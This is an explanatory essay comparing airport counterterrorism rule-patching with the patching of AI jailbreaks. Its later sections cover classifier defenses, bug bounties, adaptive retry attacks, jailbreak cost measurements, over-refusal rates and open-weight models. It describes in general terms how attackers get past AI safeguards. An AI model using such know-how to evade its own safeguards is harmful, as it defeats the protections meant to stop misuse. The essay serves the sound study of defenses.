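In the example, each use of route D is worth 0.25 more to the attacker than an attack on the station. If developing D takes resources worth 0.3, it is worth inventing only if he can use it at least twice. A government that responds quickly can therefore discourage invention, even if each of its rules is narrow. Patching ends when there are few good routes and new ones take a lot of resources to develop compared with what the attacker can gain from them before they close. It never ends if he can easily produce variations that work about as well as the old route.

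The number of routes also depends on how broadly a government writes its rules. There are only a few ways to get a bomb onto a plane: on a passenger, in a cabin bag, in a checked bag, in cargo, or with the help of an insider. But a bomb can be hidden in thousands of different objects. The 2010 limit on toner cartridges covered one of them, and a government could keep adding such rules indefinitely. A CT scanner that examines every bag covers printers, laptops and meat grinders. A finite set of rules that broad could in principle cover every route, provided the equipment works.

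The model assumes that the attacker knows every option and its chance of success, but many attackers do not. A commenter on Schneier's essay wondered how many people too unimaginative to invent a tactic would copy one they had heard about if nobody guarded against it. Closing route A gains the full 0.5 against a copycat who knows no other route. If a quarter of attackers are copycats and the rest can switch to B, the average gain is 0.2, twice what the basic model gives. Copying was common among the hijackers of the early 1970s, so this is a serious objection to the claim that narrow rules are useless.

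The model also favors the government by assuming that a failed attack is worth nothing to the attacker. But after its printer bombs failed in 2010, Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula boasted about the security costs it had imposed. Suppose the government's reaction to any airline plot is worth 0.15 to the attacker, whether or not the bomb explodes. With A and B closed, route C is then worth 0.25 to him, more than the train station. He keeps trying to bomb planes even though he will probably fail, because he expects another expensive rule.

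### Schneier's alternative

Schneier would spend the money on measures that work whatever the plot. He describes an attack as a sequence of planning, recruiting, funding, practice, execution and aftermath. Intelligence and investigation can interrupt the early stages, and emergency response limits the damage at the end. A checkpoint rule applies in between and works only if the government has guessed the method correctly.

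Schneier's favorite example was the liquid-bomb plot of 2006. In *Focus on terrorists, not tactics*, he called the arrests a victory for intelligence and investigation. In 2009 he added that the police would have caught the plotters whatever target and explosive they had chosen. That is very likely true, because officers were following the men rather than searching for liquids.

After the Detroit attempt, Schneier suggested in Reason's *The TSA vs. Homeland Security* that Americans would be safer if TSA's budget were cut and the money spent on intelligence, then cut further to pay for more investigation. But analysts had just missed the warnings about Abdulmutallab. Intelligence is a general measure in the model's sense, but it sometimes fails, and that is when a checkpoint is most useful. This weakens Schneier's proposal, in the 2009 essay, to return airport security to its level before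 September 2001, when checkpoints searched mainly for metal.

Schneier wrote that terrorists "don't care what they blow up", which in the model would make the train station worth nearly as much to them as a plane. But earlier in the same essay he accepted that planes are more attractive than most targets because a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. If so, driving attackers away from aviation has value even when they attack something else.

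In *Tactics, Targets, and Objectives*, Schneier accepts a narrow measure when its benefits justify the cost, as with reinforced cockpit doors, or when attackers use the same tactic repeatedly. Reinforced doors fit the model well because a hijacker who wants to fly the plane himself has no good alternative to entering the cockpit.

Whether attackers repeat a tactic is harder to judge, because it depends on how broadly you define the tactic. Attackers have repeatedly prepared bombs to wear on the body, but only Reid is known to have hidden one in his shoes. By Schneier's test, the case for searching the body is much stronger than the case for searching shoes.

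### Hawley's case for complicated attacks

Kip Hawley, the former head of TSA, defended the 100 ml limit as a way to complicate attacks rather than stop every one. In the model, a complication lowers a route's chance of success without closing it. Suppose a new rule forces an attacker using route A to involve two more people, each with an 80 percent chance of escaping police attention. Route A's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.32. That is lower than route B's chance, so the attacker does better to switch to B, and the rule gains as much as closing A completely would have.

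Schneier offers some of the best support for narrow rules. He argues that terrorism is rare largely because attacks are difficult: willing recruits are scarce, plans are hard to coordinate and mistakes are easy to make. If he is right, a rule that adds a step to a plot already likely to fail can do a lot of good.

Hawley also recognized the danger of narrow rules. He wrote in his 2008 blog post that when TSA fixates on one thing, "you have to be concerned about opening up something elsewhere". He wanted TSA to reduce the risk from known methods such as shoe bombs and liquids while keeping enough other measures to disrupt plots it did not know about. He said the keys were "balance, flexibility, and unpredictability".

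Guarding routes at random can stop more attacks than always guarding the same one. Suppose the government has one inspection team that stops every attack on whichever route it is guarding. If it always guards A, the attacker uses B and has a 0.4 chance of success. If it guards A on five days out of nine, chosen at random, and B on the other four, an attack on either route has about a 0.22 chance of success. One team then achieves almost as much as closing both routes permanently. This works only if the schedule stays secret and the attacker can't see the team, turn around and come back another day.

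Schneier and Hawley disagreed less than their followers might expect. Both valued intelligence work, and both worried about concentrating on the last plot. They disagreed mainly about how much to spend at the checkpoint, and only Hawley had to answer for what got through it.

### How four terrorist movements responded

Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, studied how attackers respond to new government defenses. Their book *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), written for the Department of Homeland Security, covers Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA). It sorts the groups' responses into four types, all of which have parallels in attacks on airliners.

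| Type of response | Example from RAND | Parallel in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the group operates | Choosing members who did not fit the police profile | Disguising altered bottles as unopened drinks in 2006 |
| Change its technology | New weapons to overcome stronger defenses | Bombs without metal |
| Avoid the defense | Attacking less protected places | Sending parcels after the Detroit attempt failed |
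| Attack the defense | The IRA's bombing of a forensic laboratory in 1992 | Hijackers shooting their way onto a plane in 1972 |

Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant Islamist group, combined these responses to border controls when it needed to move people between several countries. Some members used false documents. The group also chose forms of transport with looser checks and attempted secret crossings that avoided officials altogether. Better detection of forged passports would have blocked only the first of these methods.

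RAND found that the groups had worked out responses to many kinds of defenses. Its interviewees said that no technology could solve the problem alone, and that a new device helps most before the enemy has time to adapt. These findings support the claim that attackers adapt, but they do not make the defenses worthless, because adapting could be expensive.

Some of the IRA's responses took almost no effort, such as wearing baseball caps to hide from security cameras, but others were a continual burden. Members had to search cars and buildings for tracking and listening devices, which took time from other work. Larger bombs could overcome stronger buildings, but they did more damage to bystanders whose support the group wanted. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, said technology had brought the IRA "to a standstill where it could move very, very little". Interviewees told RAND that the burden mattered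 more in Britain, where the IRA relied on small, isolated cells, than in Northern Ireland, where it had more people. Most plots against airliners have also depended on small cells, so such burdens may hurt them more than they would hurt a large movement.

RAND's cases probably make adaptation look easier than it is. The IRA's campaign lasted about 30 years, and a group defeated in its first year by a new defense would have left much less to study. The researchers also relied largely on public information, and they acknowledge that some defenses the groups never overcame probably remain secret.

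The book mainly considers a group's first response to a new defense. RAND says that over several rounds, one side may run out of practical ways to adapt, or the contest may never end. It advises governments to compare the resources a defense requires with the resources needed to defeat it, and to keep alternatives ready for when the defense stops working. By that standard, a rule that takes up millions of hours of passengers' time is a bad choice if an attacker can get around it with an afternoon's thought, even if it works perfectly against the old method.

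### Why officials keep old rules

Governments could follow this advice by dropping a rule once attackers have found a way around it, but they seldom do. Schneier's explanation is that officials want to avoid blame. In his 2007 essay *CYA Security* (short for "cover your ass"), he wrote that "it's basic job preservation to defend against what the terrorists tried last time". Officials who miss a new method can say that nobody expected it, but they don't have that excuse if they miss a repeat of a famous plot.

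Schneier thought the same fear kept innocent people on the no-fly list, since nobody wants to be the person who removed the next terrorist. He also gave the example of Boston, where police had recently shut down parts of the city over blinking advertising signs that looked like movie bombs, a response that cost more than $1 million. He noted that if a bomb in an ordinary backpack had exploded in a cinema, nobody would have asked why the police had failed to notice it.

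Fear of blame can keep a rule in place even if the rule does nothing. Suppose a particular method of attack is equally likely with or without the rule. Repealing the rule would save every passenger some time without changing the danger. But if an attack by that method then happened, everyone would know which official had signed the repeal. Keeping the rule is therefore safer for the official's career, because the time saved by repeal would be spread over millions of people, few of whom would know whom to credit.

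*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) uses a formal model of voters, a government and a terrorist group. The government can spend on measures aimed at particular tactics, which voters can see, or on general measures, which they can't. In the model, electoral pressure leads the government to spend more on visible measures than would be best for security. This overspending is worse when terrorists can choose from many tactics, which is also when narrow measures are easiest to avoid. The model does not show how large the effect is in practice, or that any particular airport rule results from it.

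A rule may also last because it still deters people. A useful rule and one that survives only through fear of blame can look the same from outside. The best evidence comes from cases in which the security agency itself decided a restriction was no longer worthwhile and tried to relax it.

In December 2005, TSA allowed scissors with blades up to four inches and tools up to seven inches back into the cabin so that officers could concentrate on explosives. Locked, reinforced cockpit doors and passengers willing to fight back had made another hijacking with small blades much less likely to succeed. The change went ahead despite objections from flight attendants' unions.

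Hawley became more critical of TSA after he left in 2009. In a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* essay, he called airport security broken and proposed removing most items from the banned list and lifting the limit on liquids. He wrote that while he was in charge, TSA had kept the ban on knives because it considered the issue too emotional, even though the risk they posed had fallen.

His successor, John Pistole, tried it the next year. In March 2013 Pistole announced that passengers could soon carry small folding knives with blades up to 2.36 inches long, along with some sports equipment. He gave much the same reasons TSA had given for allowing scissors. Box cutters, which people associated with the September 2001 hijackers, would still be banned. Flight attendants, pilots, several airlines and many members of Congress opposed the plan. TSA postponed it in April, a week after the Boston Marathon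 bombing, and abandoned it in June.

Passengers could still carry scissors with four-inch blades but not a pocketknife with a two-inch blade. The danger to the plane does not easily explain that difference. Knives were much more strongly associated with September 2001, and any official who allowed them would have been easy to blame for a stabbing. But opponents of allowing knives also had a reasonable safety argument. A locked cockpit door protects the pilots and keeps a hijacker from the controls, but the flight attendants are in the cabin with the passengers. TSA was mainly trying to prevent the loss of an aircraft, while the crew also worried about being stabbed.

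## Patching AI jailbreaks one at a time

Companies train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak gets around this training. An attacker can type one into the same box any other customer uses, without breaking into the company's computers.

In June 2026 a cybersecurity researcher got past the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, in less than 48 hours, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). A jailbreak also prompted the US government to impose export controls. By July 1 Fable 5 was back in service with a new classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. The classifier stopped the technique behind the export controls "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault's *Anthropic's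 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That may or may not have been the technique in the June report. Like the 3-1-1 rule, the new classifier was a response to a method someone had already found.

### From a report to a patch

A typical patch goes through five steps.

1. Someone reports a working jailbreak. It may be an outside researcher, a participant in a bug bounty (a program that pays people for finding flaws) or an employee who monitors suspicious use.
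2. The company has a language model write many similar examples, so that the patch covers more than the exact wording in the report.
3. It retrains the main model or a classifier on these examples, mixed with harmless requests.
4. It measures false refusals, the harmless requests that the new version blocks. If there are too many, it can make the classifier less sensitive, at the price of missing more attacks.
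5. It releases the new version and watches for attempts to get around it.

Software companies handle reports of ordinary bugs in much the same way. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on *From bugs to bypasses*, which explores how far the companies' practice can be adapted to AI safeguards.

Ordinary bugs are easier to fix for good than jailbreaks, because a programmer can often find the faulty line of code and correct it. A language model learned to refuse from examples, so there is no such line to correct. A patch gives it more examples, which makes similar attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out.

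### "Penetrate and patch"

Computer security specialists had the same worry about patching in the early 1970s, when the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. "Tiger teams" tried to break in, programmers repaired the holes they found, and the next team usually found more. Critics called this "penetrate and patch". They pointed out that a team's failure to break in didn't prove there were no holes, and that a repair could create new ones.

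In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson recommended designing security in from the start. Every request for data would pass through one small piece of software, simple enough for people to check completely.

Nobody has built an equivalent for language models. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) explain in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that the developer's instructions, the user's message and any attached documents reach the model as a single stream of text. The model has no reliable way to tell commands from mere content. Attackers also still have their old advantage. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) write in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that an attacker needs one prompt that works, while a defender has to anticipate many kinds of attack and repeat the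 tests for each new version of a system.

Developers therefore still patch jailbreaks. Since 2024, much of the research has focused on making each patch cover more attacks or developing defenses before attacks appear.

### One example of each attack

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues assumed that no defense would hold for long, since attackers had publicly broken even some of the best ones within hours of release. They measured how well a defense could be repaired after a single observed attack.

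The researchers studied six known types of attack and three language models. For each type, they gave the defender one successful example. A language model then tried to imitate it 1,000 times, and the researchers used the results to train a guard, a small classifier that checks the user's input. They tried five ways of using the examples, and retraining the guard worked best. They tested the guard on new attacks of the same types and on altered versions it had not been trained on.

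With one example per type, the retrained guard cut the success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate averaged about 1.3 percent when the guard trained on the imitations and 12 percent when it trained only on the original examples, repeated many times.

False refusals barely rose. But the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same public collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped keep false refusals low. A company's customers might see more of them.

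The 15-fold figure shows that a patch can be much broader than the report that prompted it. But the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so the test did not measure how the patch would fare against an attacker who studied the new guard and adjusted the attack to beat it. Each altered version also belonged to one of the six known types. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system responds may be able to exploit it.

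They also say that rapid response works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do harm, because the company has time to notice and patch the jailbreak. The patch comes too late if a single answer can do great harm.

### Rules written before the attack

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried to block attacks that nobody had reported yet. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. On chemical weapons, the list allows the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone acquire restricted chemicals.

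A language model then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off.

The constitution describes a harmful subject regardless of how an attacker tries to reach it, so it is more like a CT scanner than a limit on toner cartridges. It can work against a new jailbreak as long as the classifier still recognizes the subject.

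The tests focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. One apparent success depended on a software error that let a little more text through after the classifier had raised an alarm. A good classifier can therefore fail because of the system around it, just as a good airport scanner can fail because an officer misses what it flags.

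The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent against the same model without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The computing power needed rose by 23.7 percent.

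These results come from two systems. People had attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, but the reported evidence for the practical version came from testing it on a fixed set of prompts.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to make a model guarded by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

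Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses.

Both points are fair, but a real attacker could also have more than a week. The result fits the 1970s criticism well. Participants in the earlier bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but participants in a public challenge of similar size found one.

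The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the earlier bounty because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because they were mainly worried about a novice who needs help with nearly every step of making a weapon and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on three questions in ten would not get that person far. It might be enough for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, so Willison's objection applies more strongly to skilled attackers.

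### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

Anthropic's next version appeared in January 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first had people attack the older design again. They found 13 serious jailbreaks, meaning ones that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The old classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and some attacks made each look harmless by itself.

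The researchers therefore trained one classifier to read the answer together with the request. This took 50 percent more computing power, so they added a first check that needs very little, called a linear probe. The main model already computes a long list of numbers as it writes each word. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The researchers estimate that for one mid-sized model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier takes roughly 8 billion.

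Only exchanges with a suspicious score go on to the larger classifier, about 5.5 percent of traffic. For those, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The arrangement resembles a body scanner followed by a pat-down.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious jailbreaks found | Found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
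|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Their one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and none of their attacks answered all eight questions in enough detail to count as universal.

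The savings in computation are large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, they would have expected to find about four in 198,000 attempts, and by luck alone they would have found one or none more than a tenth of the time. The three newer designs together give better evidence, with eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, or about eight per million, compared with 19 per million for the older design. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the questions and the prizes between some of the tests.

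Refusals also fell by only about a third in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design refused 0.073 percent of real traffic and the new one 0.05 percent. The drop looks larger when they compare the new rate with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025. At the new rate of one request in 2,000, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them, some rightly and some wrongly.

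Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also make the model's answers worse. Kip Hawley defended the liquids limit on similar grounds. Researchers ran two attacks on Claude Opus 4 during a difficult science test, and its score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

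Another broad defense changes the main model. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to state the intent behind a request before answering it. The training data included only 100 disguised harmful requests, plus several times as many harmless ones. The training cut the success rate of a trial-and-error attack on harmful requests from 90 percent to 7 percent for a Llama model, but only from 99 percent to 49 percent for a Qwen model. The defense worked against attacks that were not included in the training, but its effectiveness depended heavily on the model.

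### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

The usual way to test a defense is to run a standard list of attacks with and without it. This leaves out the new wordings an attacker can try after failing. Attackers who adapt this way have beaten many published defenses that did well on fixed tests.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured the difference on two small models that anyone can download. They tested each defense on 300 harmful requests, first with fixed prompts and then with a second language model as the attacker. The attacking model could make up to ten attempts at each request, revising its approach after each reply. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

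| Defense | Success with fixed prompts | Success with up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminder of the safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Marking the user's text as untrusted | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defense, which also checks the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% |

Across both models, retrying raised the success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points. On one of the models it also reversed the ranking of two defenses, so a developer who relied on the fixed test could have picked the weaker one.

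Most of the increase came from the extra attempts themselves. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies still got through the layered defense on 41 of them. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 9.7 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64 percent of the time. The measured figure was 45 percent, probably because some requests are much harder than others and a model that refuses one of those once tends to refuse it again.

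The same formula can be applied to the Fable 5 patch. A classifier that blocks a technique 99 percent of the time may stop a smaller share of attackers, because they can try again. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a company may ban an account long before its hundredth try.

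The layered defense also raised the rate of false refusals on deliberately tricky harmless questions, from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on the Qwen model and from 8 to 25.6 percent on the Llama model.

Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to spare ordinary users by protecting the model only against prompts a classifier marked as risky. The classifier marked 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those prompts produced 73 percent of the successful attacks. They dropped the exemption, which had the same weakness as TSA's PreCheck.

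### How long a jailbreak takes

Developers cannot prove that a model is immune to jailbreaks, so testers often measure how much work it takes to break one. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on the first system. The second took an expert more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required developing a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

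The AI Security Institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards turned up dozens of weaknesses. The 40-fold rise is based on only two systems, so it shows what a developer can achieve rather than how fast the industry is improving.

Progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

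In 2026 the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is far longer than 10 minutes for a subject other than biology, though the tests may not have been alike. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because an attacker who uses software to search for jailbreaks spends money on computing instead of an expert's time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

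*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test in which the research group FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Another attacker may still succeed, as the June bypass of Fable 5 shows, though that bypass was against an earlier set of safeguards.

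Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published with Fable 5.1 on September 1, says the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the model. That does not rule out less serious ones. Because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. The classifiers still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

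### How a jailbreaker differs from a bomber

The biggest difference between the two problems is that a jailbreaker who fails can try again a minute later, while a bomber caught at a checkpoint is usually arrested and may expose the rest of the group. A check that stops nine attempts in ten may therefore deter a small terrorist cell, but it will barely slow down someone who can keep trying jailbreaks all afternoon.

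Jailbreaks also spread more easily than hijackings did. People who copied the hijackers of the early 1970s had to board a plane and risk prison, whereas anyone can paste in a working jailbreak, including people who could never have found it themselves. But a jailbreak that circulates in public will soon reach the model's developer too, and some companies look for such attacks to block them.

People near an attacker don't notice a jailbreak attempt, but if a company runs the model on its own computers, every attempt passes through its systems. The company can look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, ban them and learn from what they tried. This reduces *n*, the number of attempts in the formula above. It works less well if an attacker can easily open new accounts or find a jailbreak that the classifiers don't detect.

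AI developers can test their defenses much more extensively than TSA, which can send only a limited number of fake bombs through its checkpoints. Before relying on the 2026 classifiers, Anthropic ran them on real traffic for a month to see what they would have blocked. Testers also made 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the same system.

Helm and colleagues found that developers can shorten even these tests. In a study of 79 models, they identified the most vulnerable ones fairly accurately by combining earlier results from similar models with about 50 test prompts, rather than the 2,622 in a full test. Defenses also transferred between models that behaved alike, and defenses tuned on just three models gave most of the benefit of tuning a separate one for each model. A company that has patched one system therefore has less work to do on the next.

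Patches can also reach users quickly, because a developer can retrain a classifier and deploy it within days, without installing machines at hundreds of airports. Fable 5's new classifier was running less than three weeks after news of the June bypass. The US shoe rule and the advance data requirement for air cargo each took years to become compulsory.

AI safeguards also seem easier to relax than airport rules. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for security flaws, which Anthropic had restricted in Fable 5 a few months earlier. A company that blocks harmless work may lose customers to competitors, which TSA doesn't have. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to people and organizations it has vetted, much as PreCheck gives vetted travelers lighter screening.

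The value of a fast patch depends on what the attacker gained before it arrived. A bomb that gets through screening can kill everyone on a plane within hours. A jailbreak produces text or computer code, and an attacker who wants to build a weapon still needs materials, skill and time, which gives defenders more time to respond. But a patch cannot erase instructions that someone has already saved, and help with a cyberattack may be usable at once.

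Patching one company's model also doesn't protect the others. FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker who failed with Fable 5 could have switched to another leading model for less than $300. As in the route-choice model, a patch gains little when attackers have such a good alternative. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting only of safeguards that at least one developer already uses. If every major developer adopted it, the cheapest alternatives would cost attackers more.

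Such a standard would do little about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model's numerical weights for anyone to download and run privately. Users can undo the model's training to refuse and switch off any classifier, and the developer can't patch or recall their copies. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Airports have no real equivalent, because attackers can't take home a copy of the plane and the checkpoint, dismantle the checkpoint and practice for as long as they like.

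How much patching a closed model helps depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. According to the AI Security Institute, the leading open-weight models of 2026 had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Patching therefore helps for only a limited time before similar abilities are available without safeguards. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that it is still worth having, because governments and companies can use it to prepare. For example, they might repair vulnerable software before attackers can use a downloaded model to find its flaws.
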